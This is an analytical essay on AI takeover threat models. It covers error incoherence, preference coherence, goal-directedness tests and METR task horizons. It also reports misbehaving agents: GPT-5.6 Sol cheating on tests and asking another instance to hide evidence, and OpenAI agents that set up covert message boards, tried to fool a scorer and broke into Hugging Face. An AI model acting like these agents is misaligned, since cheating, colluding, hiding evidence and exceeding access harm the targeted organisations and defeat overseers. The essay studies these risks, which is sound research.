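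On all of these tasks, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the team also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts had substantially higher error incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Uncertainty might make a model both reason for longer and switch between answers, or a long argument might be able to reach more of the possible answers than a short one. Error incoherence fell slightly for all the models except Sonnet 4 when they were given a larger reasoning budget. So unusually long reasoning may be partly a sign that the model is having difficulty.

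Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent or less so, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Gemma3 and Llama3 models gave broadly similar results, except that Llama3's errors didn't become less consistent with size on the hardest MMLU questions. The length of a model's reasoning predicted how consistent its errors were better than model size did.

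Improvement alone could explain part of the rise in error incoherence on hard questions. If a small model passes a test 10 per cent of the time and a larger one passes it 40 per cent of the time, error incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.4. This rise gives little reason to think the larger model is less able to carry out a plan, since it succeeds more often.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. They then ran each network for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks generally ended up closer to the minimum, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

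That is the reverse of the takeover story, in which a system becomes highly competent while its goal is still wrong. But the networks trained on roughly 80 million examples of correct steps toward the right place. Nobody can give a language model that many correct examples of how to use power over a country, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model would learn competence or the right goal first in that setting.

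### Averaging out the mistakes

Scattered errors have one property that matters a lot for takeover, which is that a system can reduce them by making several attempts. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. Suppose bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, so that error incoherence is 0.75. Averaging 32 answers reduces the variance to about 0.009, and error incoherence becomes

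0.009 / (0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 0.09

The team points out that an agent in the real world often can't take an action back and try again. But it could still compare several plans before acting. If each of five copies picks the right next step 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99 per cent of the time. Voting could therefore make a model whose mistakes are random much more reliable with fairly simple scaffolding, but it wouldn't help if the copies all made the same mistake.

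The vote would also tend to produce whatever the copies usually do. If only one copy in twenty had a harmful aim, the others would outvote it, so voting helps a takeover plan only if most of the copies already share the aim.

### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

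*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, objects that the researchers measured incoherence in a narrow technical sense but drew conclusions about it in the ordinary sense. A model with almost no bias and slightly more variance would count as very incoherent, however well it achieved its goals. The post also argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. It originally said this of almost every experiment, but its author softened the wording after a commenter, David Johnston, pointed out how mixed the results were.

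One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word to use. They had studied only whether a model makes the same errors from one attempt to the next, not how few errors it makes or whether the errors within a single attempt are related.

How closely an agent's actions relate to each other within one attempt is closer to execution coherence than how similar its attempts are. Suppose researchers run an agent 30 times on the task of raising money for a charity, and in each run it chooses a different fraud early on and sees it through. Its behaviour would vary a great deal between runs, so its errors could look highly incoherent, but it would still have carried out a harmful plan in every run.

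Hägele and colleagues then changed the wording in the abstract and the blog post to "error incoherence". In the post, they also replaced the claim that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" with the claim only that it doesn't imply more coherent errors. They added a note on limitations to the post, explaining that the method needs well-defined targets and so provides little evidence about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original post, which he said the team wrote much more hastily than the paper.

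He still defends the paper, arguing that two of its three comparisons of intelligence with incoherence show a clear positive relationship, and that trends measured in small systems will predict superintelligent ones better than thought experiments will. However, those two are the survey and the networks moving downhill, and neither measures a language model. The comparison that does gave the mixed result.

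Sohl-Dickstein also denies that the paper rules out deceptive schemers by assumption. A schemer consistently brings about an outcome its developers don't want, so he expects its failures to show up as bias. That seems right for a schemer that acts on its goal during the test. One that behaves well until it thinks it can win would make only ordinary mistakes in tests, so its error incoherence would measure those mistakes rather than its pursuit of the goal.

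Johnston offered a better reason to think the results bear on takeover. One classical worry is that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations better than the aims its developers wanted to give it. Such a model would competently pursue its own objective, so it should go wrong in similar ways each time. If models mostly make scattered mistakes in new situations, that is some evidence against the worry. He thought a well-calibrated summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. That is probably about as much as they can support.

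Other commenters questioned whether inconsistent behaviour makes an agent harmless. One noted that the best strategy in some games is to move at random, so a perfect player's moves would vary from game to game. Another was willing to accept that cleverer creatures are less coherent, but thought that orcas trying to start a civilisation would still be better off living near a nematode than near people.

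It also matters why a model's errors vary. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that a model might lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have the wrong values. The post predicts that losing track of earlier information causes most of the variation in errors on long tasks. Researchers could test this by repeating the forgotten information just before the model makes its decision and seeing whether the mistake disappears. If this conjecture is right, much of today's inconsistency is a memory problem. Developers are already trying to fix that for commercial reasons, so inconsistency would be poor long-term protection against takeover.

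### Consistent preferences

Researchers measure a model's errors against a target that someone else chose, but they can also study what the model itself prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues ask language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and test whether a single set of numerical values can account for the choices. They report that models have "coherent, emergent value systems" that go beyond repeating biases in the training data, and that this coherence increases with scale.

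Consistent answers are informative because a model that answered at random would often contradict itself. Three outcomes give three pairs to ask about and eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered at random would therefore be circular a quarter of the time, while one that always followed a single ranking never would be. Mazeika and colleagues also check the expected utility property, which means that a model values a coin toss between two outcomes halfway between the values it gives each outcome.

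This evidence points in the opposite direction from the hot mess theory, but both could be right. Someone can consistently prefer being on time and still be late for a different reason every day. If a model picks each of two options half the time, a researcher using one approach might call it inconsistent, while a researcher using the other might say it values the options about equally. Sonnet 4's answers about being disconnected could fit either description.

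The choices are also uncertain evidence of a model's preferences. A model has to answer even if it has no preference, so forced choices can hide the kind of preference gap that Thornley thinks a capable agent could have. Its answers might also express opinions of the character it is playing that don't guide what it does as an agent.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why a model's consistency is hard to judge from conversation. For a chatbot, saying something and doing it are nearly the same, so when it contradicts itself, no separate action shows which statement it believes. The paper suggests that agents may be easier to study because their actions can contradict their words. For example, researchers could give a shop to a model that claims to rank honesty above profit and see whether it runs the shop that way.

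For takeover, the content of a model's preference ranking matters more than its consistency, since even a perfectly consistent ranking might have human control of the future near the top. One part of *Utility Engineering* examines temporal discounting, or how much less a model values an outcome for arriving later. That comes closer to measuring a motivational horizon, though a model's answers could show concern for the next century that its actions never reflect.

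### Testing whether a model tries

A model may be able to do a task but not make the effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model does on a task with how well it should do if it fully used its capabilities. In a height-estimation subtask, the researchers count how many measurements the model takes. Suppose a model can estimate a block's height accurately by measuring it ten times, and can also stack blocks in order of height. If it measures each block only once and builds the tower in the wrong order, it has failed through lack of persistence.

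The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four of the larger tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable trait of a model. Even when told to try hard, the models fell far short of what their abilities implied. But the researchers set the goals in these tests. A model that tried its hardest at whatever it was told to do would score very well, and this wouldn't show that it had any goal of its own.

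An agent can also reach a goal by habit. An agent that always finds the exit of a maze may be looking for the exit or repeating a learned sequence of turns, and moving a wall helps to show which. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses changes to the environment similarly. It also tests agents on tasks with several goals and examines what the model represents internally, because behaviour alone can fit more than one explanation.

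*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only shows how well some formal model fits the system. The agent that measures each block once looks half-hearted if its goal is an accurate tower, but efficient if its goal is to finish quickly. Looking inside the network doesn't remove the problem. In work the paper discusses, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal activity whether it was trained with a sparse or a dense loss function, and treated sparseness as a sign of goal-directedness. The classifier may detect the difference very well, but Xu and Rivera still had to decide that this difference was relevant to goal-directedness.

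Beliefs also make it harder to infer a model's goals from its behavior. A coding agent that deletes a failing test might want a good score and believe nobody will notice, or it might want working software and believe the test is broken. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that we can usually guess an animal's motive, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. With language models, we are often unsure about both the goals and the beliefs.

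The claim that goals depend on the observer seems to be less of a problem for predicting behavior than for defining goals. If you assume that a chess program wants to win, you can predict that it will take an unprotected queen, even in a position it has never encountered, and it will do so however you describe it. Likewise, a description of an AI's goal is useful if it predicts what the AI will do in new situations, especially when the goal conflicts with its instructions. But researchers can only test for goals they have thought of, so they could miss others.

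### Which conditions the measures bear on

Carlsmith's conditions for takeover-seeking help to sort these results.

| Evidence | Condition it bears on most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 survey | None directly, since it asks for overall impressions of coherence | Whether the raters meant the same thing by the word |
| Error incoherence | Execution coherence, but only indirectly | Whether an agent keeps to its plan within one run |
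| *Utility Engineering* | Concern for outcomes, as well as preference coherence, which is not one of the conditions | Whether stated preferences guide actions |
| *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* | Behaviour driven by planning, and execution coherence | Whether the model has goals that nobody assigned |
| *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* | Behaviour driven by planning | Whether it has goals that the researchers didn't think to test |

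The middle column doesn't cover the motivational horizon, apart from what stated preferences about time might reveal. An experiment could test it more directly by giving an agent a week-long task and an early chance to take something useful only after the task ends, such as a spare password. Researchers could repeat the week 30 times. If the agent took the password in nearly every run, kept it safe and later used it for the same purpose each time, that would show a consistent aim that outlasted the task. If it took the password in only two runs and forgot about it both times, that would be much better evidence for the hot mess theory than inconsistent answers to science questions.

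## What growth in task length does and does not measure

Models can now finish much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. The usual evidence is a chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which shows the length of task the best models can complete doubling every few months. The chart measures an ability that the patient planner in *Superintelligence* would need, but we can learn very little from it about what a model wants, or for how long. Some people still read it as a sign that such a planner is coming.

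### How METR measures a task horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% task horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

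An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks, six times in the current procedure, and METR fits a curve to the results. One can write the curve as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve reaches 80 per cent.

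A task horizon is measured by how long the tasks take people. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for two hours. METR's idea of a long task is something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only makes sense if you know what you have already tried. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

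### The trend

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR 2026). On 3 March it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The table lists the versions of the measurement separately.

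| Version | 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Original tasks | GPT-5: 2 h 17 min. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 2 h 42 min. Claude Opus 4.5: 4 h 49 min |
| Larger set, before the correction | GPT-5: about 3 h 30 min. Claude Opus 4.5: about 5 h 20 min. Claude Opus 4.6: 14 h 30 min |
| Larger set, after the correction | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 h. Claude Mythos Preview: at least 16 h |

GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55 per cent only because METR changed the tasks. The change also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, though both figures predate the correction.

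The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend itself could still be off if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

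The horizons also depend on fairly few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most when the post was published, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity exercises and machine learning problems, which AI companies train for anyway.

By May 2026 the best models had exceeded the range of METR's test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, cites agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months. The agents did it imperfectly, but better than their measured time horizons would suggest.

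In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with new evidence on skills relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

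### A constant rate of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, measured in human time. If it completes one-hour tasks half the time, it will complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time, and in general

p = 2^(−t/h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives

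t/h = log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32

so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon for every model.

The measured ratios of 80% horizon to 50% horizon are lower than a constant failure rate would give. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would have completed 94% of 27-minute tasks instead of 80%. A constant rate also underestimates its success on long tasks. At four times its 50% horizon, a constant rate gives a 6% chance of success, while a curve through its two measured horizons gives 31%, though METR had few tasks that long to check the curve against.

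Figures from real work show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents inside the company completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate stayed constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length would square the chance of success, so the second figure would have been roughly 21 per cent.

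One possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because the worst mistakes happen while they are still working out what the task involves. Another is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. Good evidence supports the second explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an independent 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt, all six would have had the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks.

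Such differences alone can produce a low ratio. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 24 hours on familiar tasks and one hour on unfamiliar ones, with a constant failure rate within each kind. If half of all tasks are familiar, its overall 50% horizon is about 3.4 hours and its 80% horizon is about 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.20.

So many of these failures probably come from skills the model lacks, and fewer from losing track of the task. That matters for takeover because an AI can't make up for a missing skill by trying again. A plan that combined hacking, bribery, manufacturing and military command would probably include something the AI always got wrong. But it might do the parts it was good at much more reliably than its 50% horizon implies.

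Extrapolating either curve much further would be unwise. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which is hard to take seriously. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### What a long task requires of a model

Of Carlsmith's conditions for takeover-seeking, task horizon bears most directly on execution coherence. An agent can't spend the equivalent of two working days debugging a system unless its later steps fit its earlier ones reasonably well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, which would also help an agent carry out a plan despite setbacks.

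Success on a long task is better evidence about an agent's coherence than failure is, because an agent can fail for other reasons. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, describes agents that forget an earlier decision, drift from their goal or declare a half-finished job done, all of which are failures of coherence. But an agent that has never learned to use some piece of software may fail the same task while sticking to its plan perfectly, and METR's score would be the same. The software around a model also affects how long a task it can complete, so a short horizon may be due to that software rather than the model.

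If the horizon kept doubling every four months from 16 hours, it would pass a working year of 2,000 hours after seven doublings, or a little over two years. This projection should trouble critics who expect models to remain too incoherent to carry out a plan, even if progress on real work is much slower.

The trend is much weaker evidence about the motivational horizon. Three models that each finish a 16-hour programming task would get the same score even if the first cared only about passing the tests, the second wanted to do what the user asked, and the third was a schemer whose real concern was Canada's trees a century from now. METR doesn't claim to distinguish them. In its summary of an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that relied mainly on difficult long tasks, METR (2026) says it didn't try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

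An agent may also finish the work in much less time than the headline figure suggests. If it is four times as fast as a person, it finishes a 16-hour task in four hours, so a model with no goals beyond that afternoon could do it.

The measure also doesn't show whether an aim survives from one task to the next. METR runs each attempt independently, so nothing has to carry over. Chen and colleagues point out that people often confuse the length of a task with long-term memory, which is a property of the whole system. An agent could spend a week rebuilding a company's accounts, with software summarising its progress, and have no record of the work the following Monday. It's also possible for an agent that only attempts tasks of a minute or less to remember your taste in restaurants for years. A treacherous turn would need a goal to last across tasks, either in the model itself or in something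 it could read later.

### Opponents and unscored work

METR's tasks generally don't include people working against the agent. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can usually check the result. Even in a cybersecurity exercise, the agent typically attacks a prepared system that nobody defends during the exercise. In a takeover, people would change passwords, mislead the AI and cut off the power. An agent that could finish a month-long programming task might do badly at a week-long task in which people were trying to stop it.

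An AI attempting a takeover would also have to judge its own progress without a score. For example, no program can check whether a general has agreed to help or is stalling until he can call the police. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests. In the tasks Newsroom America describes, models had to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

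Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's benchmark hugely exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes in Google's data and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes in OpenAI's. Estimates based on METR's chart and a general index of AI ability are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. The people it hires are new to them, and Naam notes that someone who knew the field could be up to ten times faster.

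Naam's figures are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can do unsupervised. They are weaker evidence that AI can't do long jobs at all, because failures on short tasks can greatly reduce an 80% horizon. OpenAI's agents also doubled their estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours, from 23% in March to 46% in October.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents, working on their own, succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Some parts of a takeover, such as getting into a network, would have results that are easy to check, so training would probably improve those first. Keeping a dozen wary allies cooperating for a year is closer to the work that models still do badly.

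### Persistence without obedience

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much finishing a task can differ from following instructions. METR (2026) reported in June that Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. For example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts the attempts in which it cheated.

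| Treatment of the attempts that cheated | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, which is METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The lowest is the most sensible measure of how much work Sol can do within the rules, but it could be misleading as a measure of persistence. A model that meets an obstacle and looks for a forbidden way around it is still pursuing a result. Counting that as a failure makes the model look less able to carry out a plan than it may be.

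The highest figure is misleading in the other direction. A model that finds the answer in a hidden file may have skipped a hundred hours of work, so its success doesn't show that it could keep working for a hundred hours. Measuring persistence would require examining what Sol did in each run and how many obstacles it got past.

It is unclear how far ahead any of this behaviour was aimed. A model optimizing for a high score would gain nothing from power after the scoring is over. But the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Hiding evidence is mostly useful later, if someone investigates, so these attempts could be a sign of an aim that outlasts the task. They could also be a habit the model learned because concealment sometimes helps it pass.

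METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of cheating would make a model's time horizon easier to measure, but it would not show whether the model was obedient.

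### Whether training for long tasks lengthens motives

Someone who finds the trend alarming can reply that the two horizons may not stay separate. Developers train models on longer and longer tasks. If a model gets its reward only at the end of a month-long project, training should favour caring about outcomes a month away, and nothing guarantees that the model will stop caring when the project ends. Soares's argument about wanting things already supports a motive that lasts as long as the task. The further claim is that a model may learn a goal with no end date, such as "make this company succeed", because that goal does just as well in training as one that expires when the project ends.

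How plausible this is depends on how developers give the reward. Suppose a model chooses its actions by weighing up future rewards, and values each reward 1 per cent less for every step it has to wait. A reward 500 steps away is then worth

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

of its full value, so a model this impatient would hardly try for it. If the only reward comes at the end, training should favour more patient models. But Chen and colleagues observe that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by scoring the steps along the way. A model that gets a reward at every step can finish a very long task while caring only about the next one. Longer tasks could therefore arrive without longer motives, at least to the extent that developers rely on this kind of training. It is also possible that a model trained only on final results would learn useful habits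 and never weigh up the future at all.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would train several copies of one model on the same kind of work, giving some copies tasks that last an hour, others a day and others a week. For each length, half the copies would get a reward only at the end of the task and half would get one at every step. The researchers would then compare copies that were about equally good at a new set of tasks, so that differences in skill didn't affect the comparison.

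The new tasks would include temptations like the spare password, but taking one would slightly lower the agent's score. Some would benefit the agent before the task ended, and others a day, a month or a year afterwards. The researchers would record the longest delay for which the agent still accepted a lower score to get the benefit.

If no copy gave anything up for benefits that arrived after its task ended, however long its training tasks had been, then training had lengthened the task horizon without extending the agents' motives beyond the task. If copies trained on week-long tasks gave something up for benefits that arrived months after the task ended, and copies trained on one-hour tasks didn't, that would be strong evidence for the reply. A larger effect in the copies rewarded only at the end would suggest that the way developers give rewards was partly responsible.

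The agents would have to understand that the later benefit was real. The researchers would also have to vary the benefit, since an agent might keep a password simply because good engineers write passwords down.

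## Whether many short-lived agents can sustain one long effort

METR's chart shows the longest task one agent can finish alone, but a long project can continue after any one worker leaves. A hospital ward can treat a patient for months, even though no nurse works more than twelve hours at a time, because each nurse reads the patient's records and adds to them. If AI agents can hand over work like this, a plan could outlast every agent that worked on it, and it would matter less that a model doesn't retain its aims after a conversation ends.

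### What the software around a model adds

Scaffolding software can store a plan, list finished steps, check results, and start a fresh copy of the model with a summary when the old copy's context window fills up. In their survey, Chen and colleagues report that this software, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can finish. They add that researchers can't yet say how much of the ability comes from the model and how much from the software.

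*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of this with a benchmark, PushBench. An agent gets easy work and a target number, such as finding 50 different items of some kind in the files of an open-source program. A separate checker accepts or rejects each item, and the agent succeeds only if it reaches the target within a fixed number of steps. There were 36 of these search tasks, nine each with targets of 10, 25, 50 and 100. Because the items are easy, an agent that fails has usually lost track. It might submit the same item twice, or say it has finished when it hasn't.

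The same models ran under three controllers, which are programs that carry out a model's decisions. The plain controller did whatever the model decided. The blocking controller did the same, except that it refused to let the model stop before reaching the target. The record-keeping controller also refused early stops, and it listed the items the model had submitted, removed duplicates and moved the model on to search pages it hadn't seen. With GPT-5.4, replacing the plain controller with the record-keeping one raised the success rate from 31 to 69 per cent in one version of the agent and from 17 to 78 per cent in another.

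In a second set of tasks, agents had to complete between 3 and 20 small jobs, such as correcting an entry in a data file. The plain and blocking controllers completed none of these tasks, while the record-keeping one completed 25 to 50 per cent. So a model needed a record of what it had already done, as well as something to stop it from giving up. Commercial agents had similar trouble with the search tasks. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks with 50 items but only three of nine with 100. Developers have since released stronger models.

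The record-keeping controller added persistence through a number and a list, both of which a person could read and edit. It didn't make the model itself more persistent. PushBench also had a checker that could identify which items counted, and much of a takeover attempt would have no such checker.

Shared records can also make up for agents that often lose interest. Earlier, a plan that had to pass through twenty conversations, with a 90 per cent chance of continuing each time, survived only 12 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that 30 new agents read the notes at each stage, and each has just a 20 per cent chance of taking up the work. The chance that at least one of them does so at all twenty stages is

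(1 − 0.8³⁰)²⁰ ≈ 0.98

This assumes that the agents decide independently. Copies of one model with similar instructions might all ignore the notes, or all take them up.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems kept up a joint effort of this kind for several days. The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' messages, their actions and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked.

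On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a prepared program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, each with its own task and a limited budget. But the test's builders estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks could not be completed through the specified flaw.

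About 1,200 agents, most of them with impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for one another. By the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model powered about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. They didn't just submit the flags, because they had read the paper describing the test and believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, but the agents spent days trying to fool it, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

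### How the work passed from one agent to the next

The agent that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and in its first message on the evening of 8 July it asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and PHASEONE10841 decided that the new agent could take over its research. PHASEONE10841 sent its notes in several encoded messages. The new agent read them, worked out what it didn't need to check again, and began handing out work.

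While it was active, the successor sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this one coordinator.

The agents also developed rules. Shared resources had owners, and agents could announce a "hold" or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a backup but hesitated to use it because only the owner was allowed to write there. It looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no objections and restored the file. The owner later returned, thanked the agent and left it in charge.

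Many of the rules worked less well than that. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold, and a third accidentally posted under someone else's name and set off an action nobody wanted. So, unlike Arbital's imagined AI, copies of a model don't cooperate perfectly. But they cooperated well enough to achieve things the investigators thought even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

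Some projects made progress only because agents worked on things they would never see finished. To learn about the scorer, an agent had to submit its task, which ended its run. One agent suggested leaving behind something that would message the board when the scorer ran. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on 9 July, and then interest faded. The successor read the early results, appointed new agents to lead the project and had them look for volunteers. Early on 11 July, a volunteer's attempt revealed part of the command that ran the scorer, which later agents used in their own experiments.

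Which agent did what doesn't seem to have mattered much. Other agents had started a message board five hours before the founder started one, and the founder didn't know. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes separately. This resembles Critch's example of a group walking to a restaurant, where different people lead at different times but everyone still arrives.

The comparison works less well for what happened on 12 July. At about 01:30 a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified in the attack. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though the loss of the coordinators may be only part of the explanation, because the attack had also turned up little about the scorer. Still, agents can hand over notes more easily when they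 finish one at a time than when all the coordinators stop together.

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, but agents continued to target OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*. Cotra says in an interview for Dwarkesh Podcast, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, that agents running on a different model apparently found the old board that day. They built on what they read there and completed a project that the earlier agents had never got to work. She is relying on OpenAI's report for this, since her own inquiry covered events only up to 13 July.

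Some of the persistence may have come from training rather than notes. OpenAI says agents in training began leaving one another messages in May, when one asked if anybody had a file it needed. According to the investigators, on 6 July OpenAI wiped the message board then in use, and two days later agents trained during the earlier period found a new way to pass notes. Erasing a plan is therefore not enough if training has taught the next agents to make another.

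### Recruits and refusals

Several projects needed an agent to risk its own task to help the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, since these had less to lose. Many volunteers also believed they were bound to fail because the scorer would see that they had looked at a flag they hadn't earned. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A coordinator told it that it had no score left to lose and that the results would "save hundreds". The agent wrote that its gut opposed throwing away its remaining budget but that fairness favoured keeping its promise, and it apparently went ahead.

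This may have taken very little altruism. Let p be an agent's own chance of passing, N the number of agents an experiment would help, d the increase in each one's chance, and w how much the agent cares about another's success compared with its own. If the experiment would certainly cost the agent its task, volunteering makes sense when

w × N × d > p

Suppose the agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and the experiment would help 300 others by half a percentage point each. Then the agent would volunteer as long as w is above 0.02 / 1.5 ≈ 0.013, which means it could care about itself 75 times as much as about any other agent. Some agents refused when the trade was worse. The one that first suggested leaving messages behind pulled out of a riskier version at the last minute, because it thought the experiment might ruin its own result and would teach the others little.

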